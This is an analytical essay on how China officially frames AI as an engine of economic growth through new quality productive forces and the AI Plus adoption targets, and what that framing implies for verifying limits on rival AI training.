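# China's Official View of AI as an Engine of Economic Development, and What It Implies for Verifying Rivals' AI Training

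## How China states its AI policy, and the terms needed to read it

China has published national plans for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. In those plans and in leaders' speeches, the ruling Communist Party presents AI mainly as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, improves over time, is used in most sectors and leads to further inventions in them. On this view, AI brings benefits when factories, hospitals and offices use it. Chinese officials seldom describe AI development as a race to build a single system that would decide the contest between states. This published account is China's official framing of AI, and it may differ from what the leaders privately believe.

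The framing matters beyond economics because China and the United States have begun to talk about AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A limit on training powerful models would be a much larger step, and each government would want a way to check that the other was complying. A government that sincerely believed AI's value lies in spreading it might think it had little to lose from one missed violation, and so accept lighter checks. It would want to catch nearly every violation if it instead feared a single winning system.

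### Five terms

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, households and government. A car-parts maker adds a little to diffusion when it installs AI cameras to spot faulty castings. Officials tend to measure diffusion as a share of users. For example, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a signed Chinese commentary on AI and world order, puts the share of EU companies using AI at 13 per cent, far below the shares in China and the United States.

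Frontier training is the computing-intensive training of today's most capable models. Developers run enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. One such run produced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it ranked third on one performance index, behind two models from the American company Anthropic. Training happens inside data centres before release, so a developer can finish a run without outsiders knowing.

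AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, so that the same system could keep a company's accounts and design its engines. Chatham House notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing it. Some strategists fear that the first state to reach AGI, or to go furthest beyond it, would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let it impose its will on other states. For example, its AI might be able to silently disable a rival's nuclear command network. This worry also appears in American policy research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a strategy from the research organisation RAND for how the United States might "secure geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability.

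Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. If two states capped the computing power allowed for one training run, for example, inspectors might visit large data centres and compare the chips' usage logs with what the owners had declared. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit some kinds of limits on frontier development. Whatever the technology allows, a state must also decide on its verification demand, which is how much checking of its rival it insists on before it accepts a limit itself.

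### Who speaks for China on AI

The Chinese Communist Party sets policy and the state carries it out. Xi Jinping heads both, as the Party's general secretary and the country's president. The Politburo, a body of about twenty senior Party leaders, occasionally holds a study session, at which an expert lectures on one subject and Xi then gives instructions. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation published by the American think tank CSIS, includes a note that the choice of subject can signal what the leaders consider important. The public learns of these sessions through a readout, which is the official summary.

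The State Council, China's cabinet, turns Party decisions into national plans, and several agencies below it have a hand in AI:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency. At its press conference on 3 November 2026 it promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, which Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported with the reminder that China still has no such national law.
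- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes detailed plans for manufacturers and technology firms.
- The market regulator handles technical standards. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), its officials call those standards global public goods.
- The foreign ministry conducts diplomacy and publishes China's record of leaders' meetings.

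*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, is outside this chain. Its essays explain policy to officials but contain no orders.

### How much each kind of text counts

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, gives the basic rule that a text has the authority of whoever issues it, so an analyst first checks the issuer's place in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) applies her rule to the media. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for RAND, adds that texts the leaders approve collectively rank above all others, because the leaders have bargained over the wording. The drafters of a Party Congress report, the programme the Party adopts every five years, work through several thousand suggested revisions over about a year. AI gets little space in texts at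 that level. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, cites one instance from 2024, when the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

The table puts these rules together. Texts in its first four rows direct officials, and those in the other rows comment.

| Kind of text | What stands behind it | Example |
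|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, five-year plans | Collective agreement of the leadership | The 2024 call for AI safety oversight |
| Xi's speeches, and readouts of meetings he chairs | The top leader; Party bodies must align their own rules with his speeches | His speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| State Council plans | The cabinet, instructing ministries and provinces | The 2017 AI plan |
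| Ministry plans and statements | One ministry, within its own field | MIIT's three-year AI plan |
| *People's Daily* editorials, then its "commentator" articles | Approval by the Central Committee | Editorials on the results of a Party meeting |
| Essays under institutional pen names | The staff of a paper or department | "Zhong Sheng" in the *People's Daily* |
| Articles under a person's own name | That person's standing | Zhou's commentary of September 2026 |
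| *Global Times* | A commercial newspaper | Its threats over Taiwan |

Foreign reporters have often relied on the least authoritative Chinese sources. In the winter of 2016–17, *The Guardian* and CNN based headlines about China's intentions on *Global Times* editorials. The China Project attributes this to deadlines, since the *Global Times* reacts within hours, while an authoritative statement can take days.

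Articles signed with pen names are harder to classify. Many of the names are homophones that hint at an institution, such as "Zhong Sheng", which can sound like "voice of China". Michael Swaine, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, first called such articles quasi-authoritative but later moved them down to the upper part of the non-authoritative class.

The same difficulty applies to a *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which includes a warning about AI escaping human control. The byline gives no post or institution, which suggests a pen name, but the name is not on the chart of known writing teams that Wang reproduces. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that readers disagree about the essay as a result. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls its language on threats to human survival the strongest in such an authoritative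 outlet, while other readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion.

Xi's remarks from the same week help show the warning's official standing. He met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He did not mention human survival there. A week later, the journal's website reprinted the warning word for word in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The reprint widened the warning's audience but did not raise its official standing.

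### Set phrases, and what they can and cannot reveal

Analysts read Chinese official prose for its *tifa*, fixed phrases that sum up a political judgement and that officials must repeat exactly. According to Wang, leaders and their advisers first argue in papers that outsiders do not see. Once they agree, they choose a phrase to stand for the decision; in 1986 one reform group spent two days on the choice. Party media then announce the phrase, and officials show loyalty by repeating it. A small change in wording can therefore mark a large change in policy. In 2013, for example, the Party went from saying that markets play a "fundamental role" in allocating resources to saying that they play a "decisive role". It meant the new adjective to rule out excessive state interference.

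Official writing on AI has its own formulas. The State Council asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017, the Politburo used the phrase in 2018 and again in 2025, and Xi used it in July 2026. After nine years, readers can learn almost nothing from seeing it in a new document, but they would learn something if officials stopped using it. Newer language gets repeated too. In that July speech, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse of great speed and endurance, which must run steadily as well as fast. The next day, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, explained the comparison, and in November Qing Yuan ended the *Qiushi* essay with the same horse.

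Counting words is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. The word "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and many analysts concluded that security had become more important relative to other goals. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on who coined it, which documents contain it and who repeats it, none of which can be learned from its frequency in a single text. Readers can also be misled by the Party's habit of settling an argument with a formula that joins both sides, such as the "integrated approach to development and security". Chinese texts on AI nearly always pair growth with safety, but the pairing does not show which would take priority if they conflicted.

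The method also has firmer limits. The important arguments take place in internal papers, and the public texts that follow make policy look steadily planned, whatever happened before. Editors also choose what to leave out of a readout. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese summary does not include that phrase. In September, CBS News reported, the White House had announced that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the November readout keeps "artificial intelligence".

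Specialists can read even a full text in opposite ways. DigiChina asked several about the Politburo's 2025 session on AI. Kristy Loke inferred that China expects to win through adoption rather than through a race to AGI, while Paul Triolo summed up the leaders' mood as "game on for AI supremacy".

Miller maintains that patient readers can still learn from the old techniques, and for policy they probably can. Leaders' beliefs are harder to infer, because officials repeat formulas to show loyalty. The thousands of documents that endorse AI Plus, the government initiative to bring AI into every major sector, are therefore good evidence of what Beijing has ordered but much weaker evidence of what its leaders expect AI to become.

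### The 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is the founding text of Chinese AI policy. The State Council completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In the covering notice, the State Council tells every province and ministry to carry out the plan (*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, 2017). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) soon followed with a plan for the years to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes the MIIT plan as one of several documents that added nearer-term goals and concrete measures to the State Council's plan.

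The State Council set three dates, given here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| By | China's intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

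The figures attached to these steps all measure the size of an industry, which fits the economic framing. So does the plan's description of AI as a "new engine of economic development", with uses in manufacturing, farming, medicine, the courts and elderly care. The State Council also admitted weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Just before the plan's passage on AI as an economic engine, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and told the country to seize the strategic initiative and protect national security. It wanted a first-mover advantage, and it wanted civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. Beijing thus saw a contest between states from the start. The plan leaves open whether the aim of that contest is a richer and stronger economy or a single technical breakthrough that rivals could not counter.

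### Main dates, 2017 to November 2026

- **July 2017:** The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **December 2017:** MIIT issues its three-year plan for the AI industry.
- **October 2018:** The Politburo holds its first study session on AI.
- **September 2021:** China publishes ethics guidelines for AI.
- **September 2023:** Xi introduces "new quality productive forces", a term for growth driven by innovation.
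- **October 2023:** Xi announces a Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **March 2024:** The premier's annual report to the legislature launches AI Plus.
- **July 2024:** The Central Committee calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.
- **April 2025:** The Politburo holds its second study session on AI.
- **July 2025:** China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** The State Council issues its guiding document on AI Plus.
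- **July 2026:** China launches the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.
- **September 2026:** Xi and Trump agree in Washington on a channel for AI incidents.
- **3 November 2026:** The NDRC promises faster work on a comprehensive AI law.
- **16 November 2026:** *Qiushi* prints Qing Yuan's essay on governing AI.
- **19 November 2026:** Xi tells Trump in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control.
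- **24 November 2026:** The market regulator reports that China has led work on 78 international AI standards.
- **27 November 2026:** *Qiushi*'s website repeats the essay's warning.

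## New quality productive forces and the economics of general-purpose technology

Since 2023 the Party has made AI part of a growth doctrine it calls new quality productive forces (新质生产力). The term means growth that comes from innovation and higher productivity rather than from more labour and capital. Xi Jinping first used it when speaking about favoured industries, and officials later linked it to AI.

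### From Heilongjiang to the Politburo

China Policy's *Xi calls for 'new-quality forces of production'*, drawing on a Chinese think tank, dates the first use of "new quality productive forces" in official communications to Xi's tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang from 6 to 8 September 2023. Much of the official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges Heilongjiang to firmly grasp strategic position in China's overall development* (2023), concerns flood repairs, farming and tourism. The term appears in only one sentence, in which Xi told the province to pool its scientific resources and steer the growth of "strategic emerging industries and future industries" to form what Xinhua's translators then called "new productive forces".

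A week later, in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Lan (2023) inferred in *Developing new, high-quality productive forces* that the term mainly targeted emerging and future industries. The emerging industries included new energy, new materials and electronics. For future industries, Lan cited the five-year plan then in force, which listed quantum information, genetic technology, hydrogen and "brain-like intelligence", the article's closest reference to AI. Lan also explained the new goal partly as a response to developed countries' restrictions on technology and investment, which meant China had to find new sources of growth.

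In December 2023 Xi returned to the theme at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that sets the next year's economic policy. Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* (2024) reports that by the end of January, "new quality productive forces" had become a buzzword that hardly anyone had explained.

Xi explained new quality productive forces on 31 January 2024, at a Politburo study session on "high-quality development". The session had no outside lecturer. According to the readout, translated in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*, the members prepared on their own, four spoke about the work they oversee, and two more submitted written remarks. Xi then gave a speech, which *Qiushi* printed in full later that year.

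### What the definition contains

In the speech *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, Xi (2024) described new quality productive forces as an advanced form of productivity that is led by innovation and departs from the old pattern of growth. He attributed them to breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating the factors of production, and the upgrading of industry. The result should be better workers, tools and materials, combined in better ways.

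He also gave a measure of success, a large rise in total factor productivity. This is the part of output that economists cannot explain by more labour or more capital. They usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

*productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)*

Suppose an economy grows by 5% in a year while its capital stock grows by 6% and hours worked stay the same. If capital earns 40% of national income, the extra capital accounts for 2.4 points of the growth. The other 2.6 points are growth in total factor productivity. They may come from new technology, but also from better management, workers moving out of low-paid farming, or errors in the statistics.

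The choice of measure fits Xi's complaint in the same speech that some officials go back to "inefficient expansion" whenever they run into difficulties. An official who builds another unneeded industrial park adds to capital but not to this remainder. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* gives a longer-term reason to use resources more efficiently, which is that Beijing will have fewer of them to draw on in the coming decades.

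The Chinese readout calls a large rise in total factor productivity the "core sign" (核心标志) of new quality productive forces, and a later collection of Xi's remarks in Qiushi repeats the phrase. The official English version of the speech omits the phrase and mentions higher productivity only as one aim among several, so English readers can miss how much weight the measure carries.

### Productive forces and relations of production

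The doctrine's vocabulary comes from Marx. Productive forces, in Lan's summary, are the combined power of labour and the means of production, such as land, factories and raw materials. Relations of production are the arrangements for who owns those means, who directs the work and how people divide the proceeds. Marx held that the forces tend to outgrow the relations, which then hold production back until they change.

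Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024), a commentary for officials, updates the three classical elements of the productive forces. The labourers should be experts and skilled technicians instead of people doing simple repetitive work. The instruments of labour are new machines and tools. The subjects of labour, the things people work on, now include data as well as physical materials.

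An asphalt plant in Shandong shows how officials apply this scheme to AI. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) reports that operators used to watch and adjust the controls for long periods whenever the raw material changed. An AI model now makes the adjustments, and control-room staff intervene by hand over 80% less often. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, says such industrial AI reshapes the factors, tools and organisation of production, which is close to the Marxist list. The article gives no figures for output or cost, so readers cannot calculate the plant's gain in total factor productivity.

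Each half of the Marxist pair justifies a different kind of policy. "Productive forces" justifies spending on research, equipment and skills. The Party has long treated such spending as socialist work. Mao said the purpose of socialist revolution was to liberate the productive forces, and Deng Xiaoping called developing them the fundamental task. Xi drew on earlier Marxist theory and called them "the final cause of all social and political changes". A leader who takes that literally has a reason to judge AI by its effect on production.

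Officials can use the phrase "relations of production" to justify changing institutions. Mao's government used it to justify collective farms and state ownership of industry. Xi's speech does not discuss ownership, and many market economists would welcome the changes he asked for. He wanted to clear bottlenecks in the economic and scientific systems, let capital and talent move to their best uses, and reward people for knowledge, technology and data as well as for labour. C. H. Kwan's overview for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, likewise lists market reform and the use of data as a new factor of production. A rule that let hospitals license their scans to AI developers would be a reform of this kind. But Xi assigned the work to both the "visible hand" of government and the "invisible hand" of the market, so officials can cite the same passage to support either deregulation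 or closer planning.

### How far the term stretches

In September 2023 "new quality productive forces" referred to emerging and future industries. Four months later Xi's speech extended it to traditional factories, seed technology, farm machinery and green finance. A term this broad is open to the criticism that it is a slogan local governments can attach to any industry they already wanted to subsidise.

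Some of the doctrine's supporters share the worry. Lin, Chen and Fu (2025) warn in *新质生产力理论*, a Peking University paper, that a headlong rush could turn the idea into a slogan in theory and a bubble in practice. Justin Yifu Lin, the first author, is a former chief economist of the World Bank. They describe new quality productive forces as a dynamic theory of how advanced production emerges, and say it is a mistake to read the term as a list of industries or technologies. What counts as advanced depends on a place's labour, capital and resources, so they want separate policies for industries in which China leads, those in which it is catching up, those that need to relocate or change, those in which a newcomer can overtake by switching to a new technology, and those that matter strategically. Xi makes a similar point with the phrase "according to local conditions", which *Qiushi* used as the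 title of its collection.

This answers the charge that the term is only a list of fashionable technologies. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the term excludes nothing, because almost any industry would fit one of the five groups. Total factor productivity is a stricter test, but statisticians usually estimate it for whole economies or sectors, and after the fact, so a mayor cannot use it to decide whether a new robot park deserves a subsidy.

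Guo and Xu (2026) object on different grounds in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, arguing that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation form a vicious cycle that prevents China from leading such a revolution. If they are right, the doctrine's emphasis on supply is a problem by Xi's own measure, total factor productivity. Idle factories count as capital but produce nothing, so overcapacity lowers productivity however modern the machines are.

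### How AI entered the doctrine

Xi's January 2024 speech does not mention AI, but other texts connect AI to the new quality productive forces. Dong's *"AI Plus" Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* quotes Xi on joining AI to the "real economy" and so speeding up the new productive forces. Dong adds a term from Western economics, writing that AI has the typical characteristics of a general-purpose technology.

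The two vocabularies now often appear together. A June 2025 article in China Daily called AI a general-purpose technology that also helps to "reshape production relationships". Another, from March 2026, compared AI to electricity and presented AI Plus as a way to foster new quality productive forces. Similar ideas appear in more authoritative texts. Xi said in April 2025 that new quality productive forces must have "a more prominent strategic position" in the five-year plan for 2026–2030. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) interprets the Party's recommendations for that plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology that drives these forces.

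American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes this as perhaps the most influential Chinese view of AI, in both practice and policy. According to the essay, however, the central government has not settled on one approach and is supporting several.

### The Western theory

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technology in 1995. In their account, such a technology prompts further inventions, which in turn increase demand for improvements to it. For example, better chips make it worthwhile to write new software, and the new software increases demand for still better chips.

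The loop can also stall. Chip makers invest less if they doubt that new software will use their chips, and software firms invest less if they doubt that chips will improve. Each firm also pays for its own inventions, while others get part of the benefit. Firms may therefore invest too little and too late, which gives governments a reason to coordinate the two industries or to act as a large early customer.

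Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, turned this economic theory into one about the rise of great powers. Many scholars had held that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, or "leading sectors". Ding argues in his 2024 book that a state rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The reviews in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, go through his historical cases:

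- Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could bring machinery into ordinary workshops.
- Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread more widely through the American economy and productivity there surged in the 1990s.

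Ding finds that the winner in each case had a broad base of people with ordinary engineering skills. He calls the schools and training systems that teach these skills "skill infrastructure".

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was worse at spreading innovations than at producing them. He grouped indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index by these two abilities and averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China's average rank was 13.8 for producing innovations, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading them, compared with 26.9 for the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) repeats the finding and compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also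 better at science than at putting inventions to use. The rankings predate ChatGPT and AI Plus, so they describe the weakness that Beijing set out to correct and cannot show whether it has succeeded.

Not all the reviewers are convinced. David Kang objects that Japan, with a far smaller population, was never likely to match the American economy, however well it used computers. He points to Ding's own figure that productivity gains accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007, and infers that China may be better placed to catch up than Japan was. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's was at about 65% when Ding wrote. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory explains past revolutions but offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose.

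### Where the two theories agree and where they part

Xi and Ding agree that a country gets rich from a technology by using it in many industries. Xi wants firms to apply new science promptly to existing factories as well as new ones. Both also expect institutions to adapt. Xi's call to bring the teaching of science and skills into line with industry resembles Ding's skill infrastructure, though Xi puts it in Marxist terms. Chinese policy scholars know Ding's work, and a Tsinghua University institute interviewed him about it for CISS's *Technology Diffusion and National Strength* (2025). But the interview came more than a year after Xi's speech, so it is not evidence that Ding influenced the doctrine.

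Xi and Ding differ most over invention. Xi puts "original and disruptive" innovation first among his five tasks and asks for the whole nation's resources to go into core technologies. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy finds that official writing on new quality productive forces also stresses disruptive, home-grown technology, along with the spread of technology into traditional industries. This view is partly the leading-sector thinking that Ding rejects. Drezner, summarising Ding, writes of "China's obsession with leading sectors".

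Xi and Ding also disagree about foreign technology. Xi wants China to control its own industrial chains. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, so he sees the ability to absorb foreign inventions as a strength. Xi's preference has a security reason, since Washington can cut off chips in a way that nobody could cut off knowledge of the steam engine. But firms that must wait for a domestic substitute, or accept a worse one, will adopt the technology more slowly.

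*Qiushi*'s commentary tells officials that some countries seized an industrial revolution and became world powers "in one leap". Ding, however, describes a long delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity, and Drezner recalls Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Officials who expect a leap may abandon diffusion policies too early or report successes that have not happened.

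### A worked example

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows why a government might prefer wide use to the best model. Let the gain to an economy, as a share of its total costs, be:

*gain = adoption share × share of tasks affected × cost saved on those tasks*

AI affects 20% of tasks in each of two countries. One country has the better AI model, which cuts the cost of each task it affects by 30%, but only 20% of its economy uses it. The other country's weaker model cuts the cost by 25%, and 60% of its economy uses it.

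| Case | Adoption | Tasks affected | Cost saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, little used | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Weaker model, widely used | 60% | 20% | 25% | 3.0% |

The country with the weaker model gains two and a half times as much. The other country could match that gain without more users only if its model saved 75% of the cost of each task. It would probably find it easier to raise adoption from 20% to 50%, which would have the same effect. This example illustrates Ding's argument, which he still makes. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he puts implementation ahead of innovation.

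The example assumes that both models affect 20% of tasks. A better model may be able to do work that the weaker one cannot. If the better model affected 50% of tasks, it would match the weaker model's 3.0% with only a fifth of the economy using it.

AI that speeds up its own improvement would widen that difference every year. Suppose the better model helps its developers so much that the share of tasks it can handle doubles annually, from 20% to 40% to 80%, while the weaker model doesn't improve. With adoption still at 20%, the leader's gain rises from 1.2% to 2.4% to 4.8%, and it passes its rival in the third year. If the rival can copy each improvement a little later, it too reaches 80% of tasks, and its wider adoption brings a gain of 12%. If it can't, the side with the early lead wins. According to American Affairs, many Americans expect something like the second outcome once AGI arrives.

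Fast-improving AI might also spread without the broad base of engineers that Ding's theory depends on. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of his reviewers, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own diffusion by replicating itself. If an AI system could install and adapt itself in a factory, the country with the best system might soon also have the highest adoption, and the trade-off in the table would disappear.

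The formula does not measure military value. A system that finds a way into an enemy's command network may have only a few dozen users, so its adoption share and calculated gain are both practically zero. Ding told the senators that his testimony had less bearing on military power, where it may be right to put innovation first. He added that armed forces also differ in how well they spread new systems through their branches, which would matter for drones or logistics but much less for a capability that a state needs to use only once. Xi was also considering military uses of science during the Heilongjiang tour. On 7 September 2023 he visited Harbin Engineering University, the successor to a military engineering institute, to hear about its contributions to national defence.

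## The AI Plus initiative and its adoption targets

AI Plus is Beijing's programme for spreading the use of AI. The phrase first appeared in the premier's annual work report in 2024, according to a report by Alibaba Cloud and the state broadcaster, 中央广播电视总台. Work reports name priorities and leave the details to later documents. The details of AI Plus followed seventeen months later, on 26 August 2025, when the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), with instructions for every province and ministry. Officials cite it as Document No. 11.

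### What Document No. 11 asks for

The State Council wants AI in six fields:

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared research datasets |
| Industry | AI in design, production and services; farm robots and drones |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, smart home devices |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, companionship for the old |
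| Governance | Faster official paperwork, disaster warnings, public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for developing countries |

Most of the AI Plus initiative fits the economic framing. Governance fits it least, because the State Council's goals in that area include using AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security".

The initiative calls for China to integrate AI broadly with the six fields by 2027, and for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by then. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90% and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered an intelligent society, a goal with no numerical target. The devices include phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables with AI built in. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as reviewing a contract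 and then filing the customs forms.

It is hard to tell what would count as reaching 70%. The Chinese original uses the same term, 普及率, for the 2027 and 2030 targets, though the standard English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The Chinese text also adds "and other applications" after devices and agents, which leaves the list open. The State Council did not say what the percentage is a percentage of.

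The penetration rate for AI phones can depend heavily on how it is measured. An official of the NDRC, the planning agency, said in July 2026 that Chinese firms had shipped over 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices in 2025. He expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, according to 朱 and 张's (2026) report for state television, *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*. Penetration would then be above half as a share of sales, but it could be far lower as a share of devices in use. Suppose people keep a phone for four years, total sales stay level, and the AI share of sales over those years rises from 0% to 10%, 30% and then 60%. Only 25% of the phones in use would be AI phones.

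The target also combines consumer devices and work software in a single percentage, so a city could conceivably reach 70% because its residents replaced their phones, even if no local firm changed how it operates.

### Models, chips and very large clusters

The document has fourteen numbered items, six on the fields and eight on support for them. Two of the support items matter most for frontier training. Item 7, on models, calls for basic theory, new model architectures, exploration along several technical paths, and more efficient ways to train and run models. Item 9, on computing power, calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and their software, and for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The other six support items cover data, the conditions for applying AI, open-source software, skilled people, finance and regulation, and safety. None of the fourteen items sets a target for model size,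 chip speed or the number of chips in a cluster.

The term "AGI" does not appear in the text. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would find no words in the document about AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He was wrong about chips, which item 9 covers. He also said the omission did not mean that Beijing failed to see the importance of either, and that the government had chosen to put more weight on diffusion.

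The document's proportions poorly reflect the state's overall effort, because Beijing directs chip development through other channels. One is the open call, in which the government posts a technical task and any capable team may apply. The *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), an applicants' guide to one such call, lists a chip for training large models as its first task. By 2027 the chip should work with over 90% of large models. In half precision, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, it should reach at least 90% of the computing performance of advanced international training chips. The guide also calls for a cluster that runs models with more than 100 billion parameters within set limits on delay and downtime.

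An engineer can test whether a chip meets a specification like that, but nobody can test whether the 70% target has been met until someone defines it. Where Beijing is trying to catch up at the frontier, its goals are at least as concrete as its goals for diffusion. In China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025), Sun Xin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, described policy as putting "equal emphasis" on innovation and application. That description seems to fit the whole set of documents better than Gong's reading of one of them.

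### How a target becomes action

The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI Plus. The business outlet Yicai (2026) reported in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation, explained the method on 3 November 2026 as one of points, lines and surfaces. The points are single uses of AI, or "scenarios", such as driverless trucks in a mine. The lines are whole industries, which get shared test sites. The surfaces are the rules and sector plans that cover everyone. Among scenarios, the NDRC prioritises dangerous, dirty and exhausting work, including mining, work at height and disaster rescue, where automation is easiest to defend to workers.

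**Ministries write sector plans.** The first, the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), is dated 4 September 2025, two weeks after the State Council completed Document No. 11. By 2027 the two agencies want at least five specialised large models in deep use in power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas. They also want at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy, 100 typical scenarios and 100 technical standards. In one of the scenarios, a model combines weather data with the records of wind and solar farms to forecast their output, so grid operators know how much other power they will need.

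The State Council set its adoption target as a percentage, and the energy planners turned it into a number of models, projects and scenarios. Officials can check these numbers easily, but they don't show how many companies use AI, because a hundred working scenarios could be spread across a hundred companies or only five.

**Provinces and cities write their own plans.** Chongqing, a south-western municipality with the rank of a province, issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* in December 2025 (Chongqing's government, 2025). The city promised over 70% penetration of devices and agents by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80% by 2027. In its plan for the rest of the decade, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), it repeated the national target of over 90% by 2030 and added its own goal of a core intelligent-economy industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

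**State-owned firms go first.** Beijing appoints the heads of the largest state companies and can tell them to try things that a private firm might put off. By July 2026, the NDRC had pushed state firms to open over 1,000 "scenarios", real operations that AI developers can work on. The commission that supervises the centrally owned firms has published about 100 scenarios of its own as benchmarks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. These firms have also built over 100 industry-specific models and pooled more than 1,000 datasets in energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance. State-owned telecom operators are building computing clusters under the same programme.

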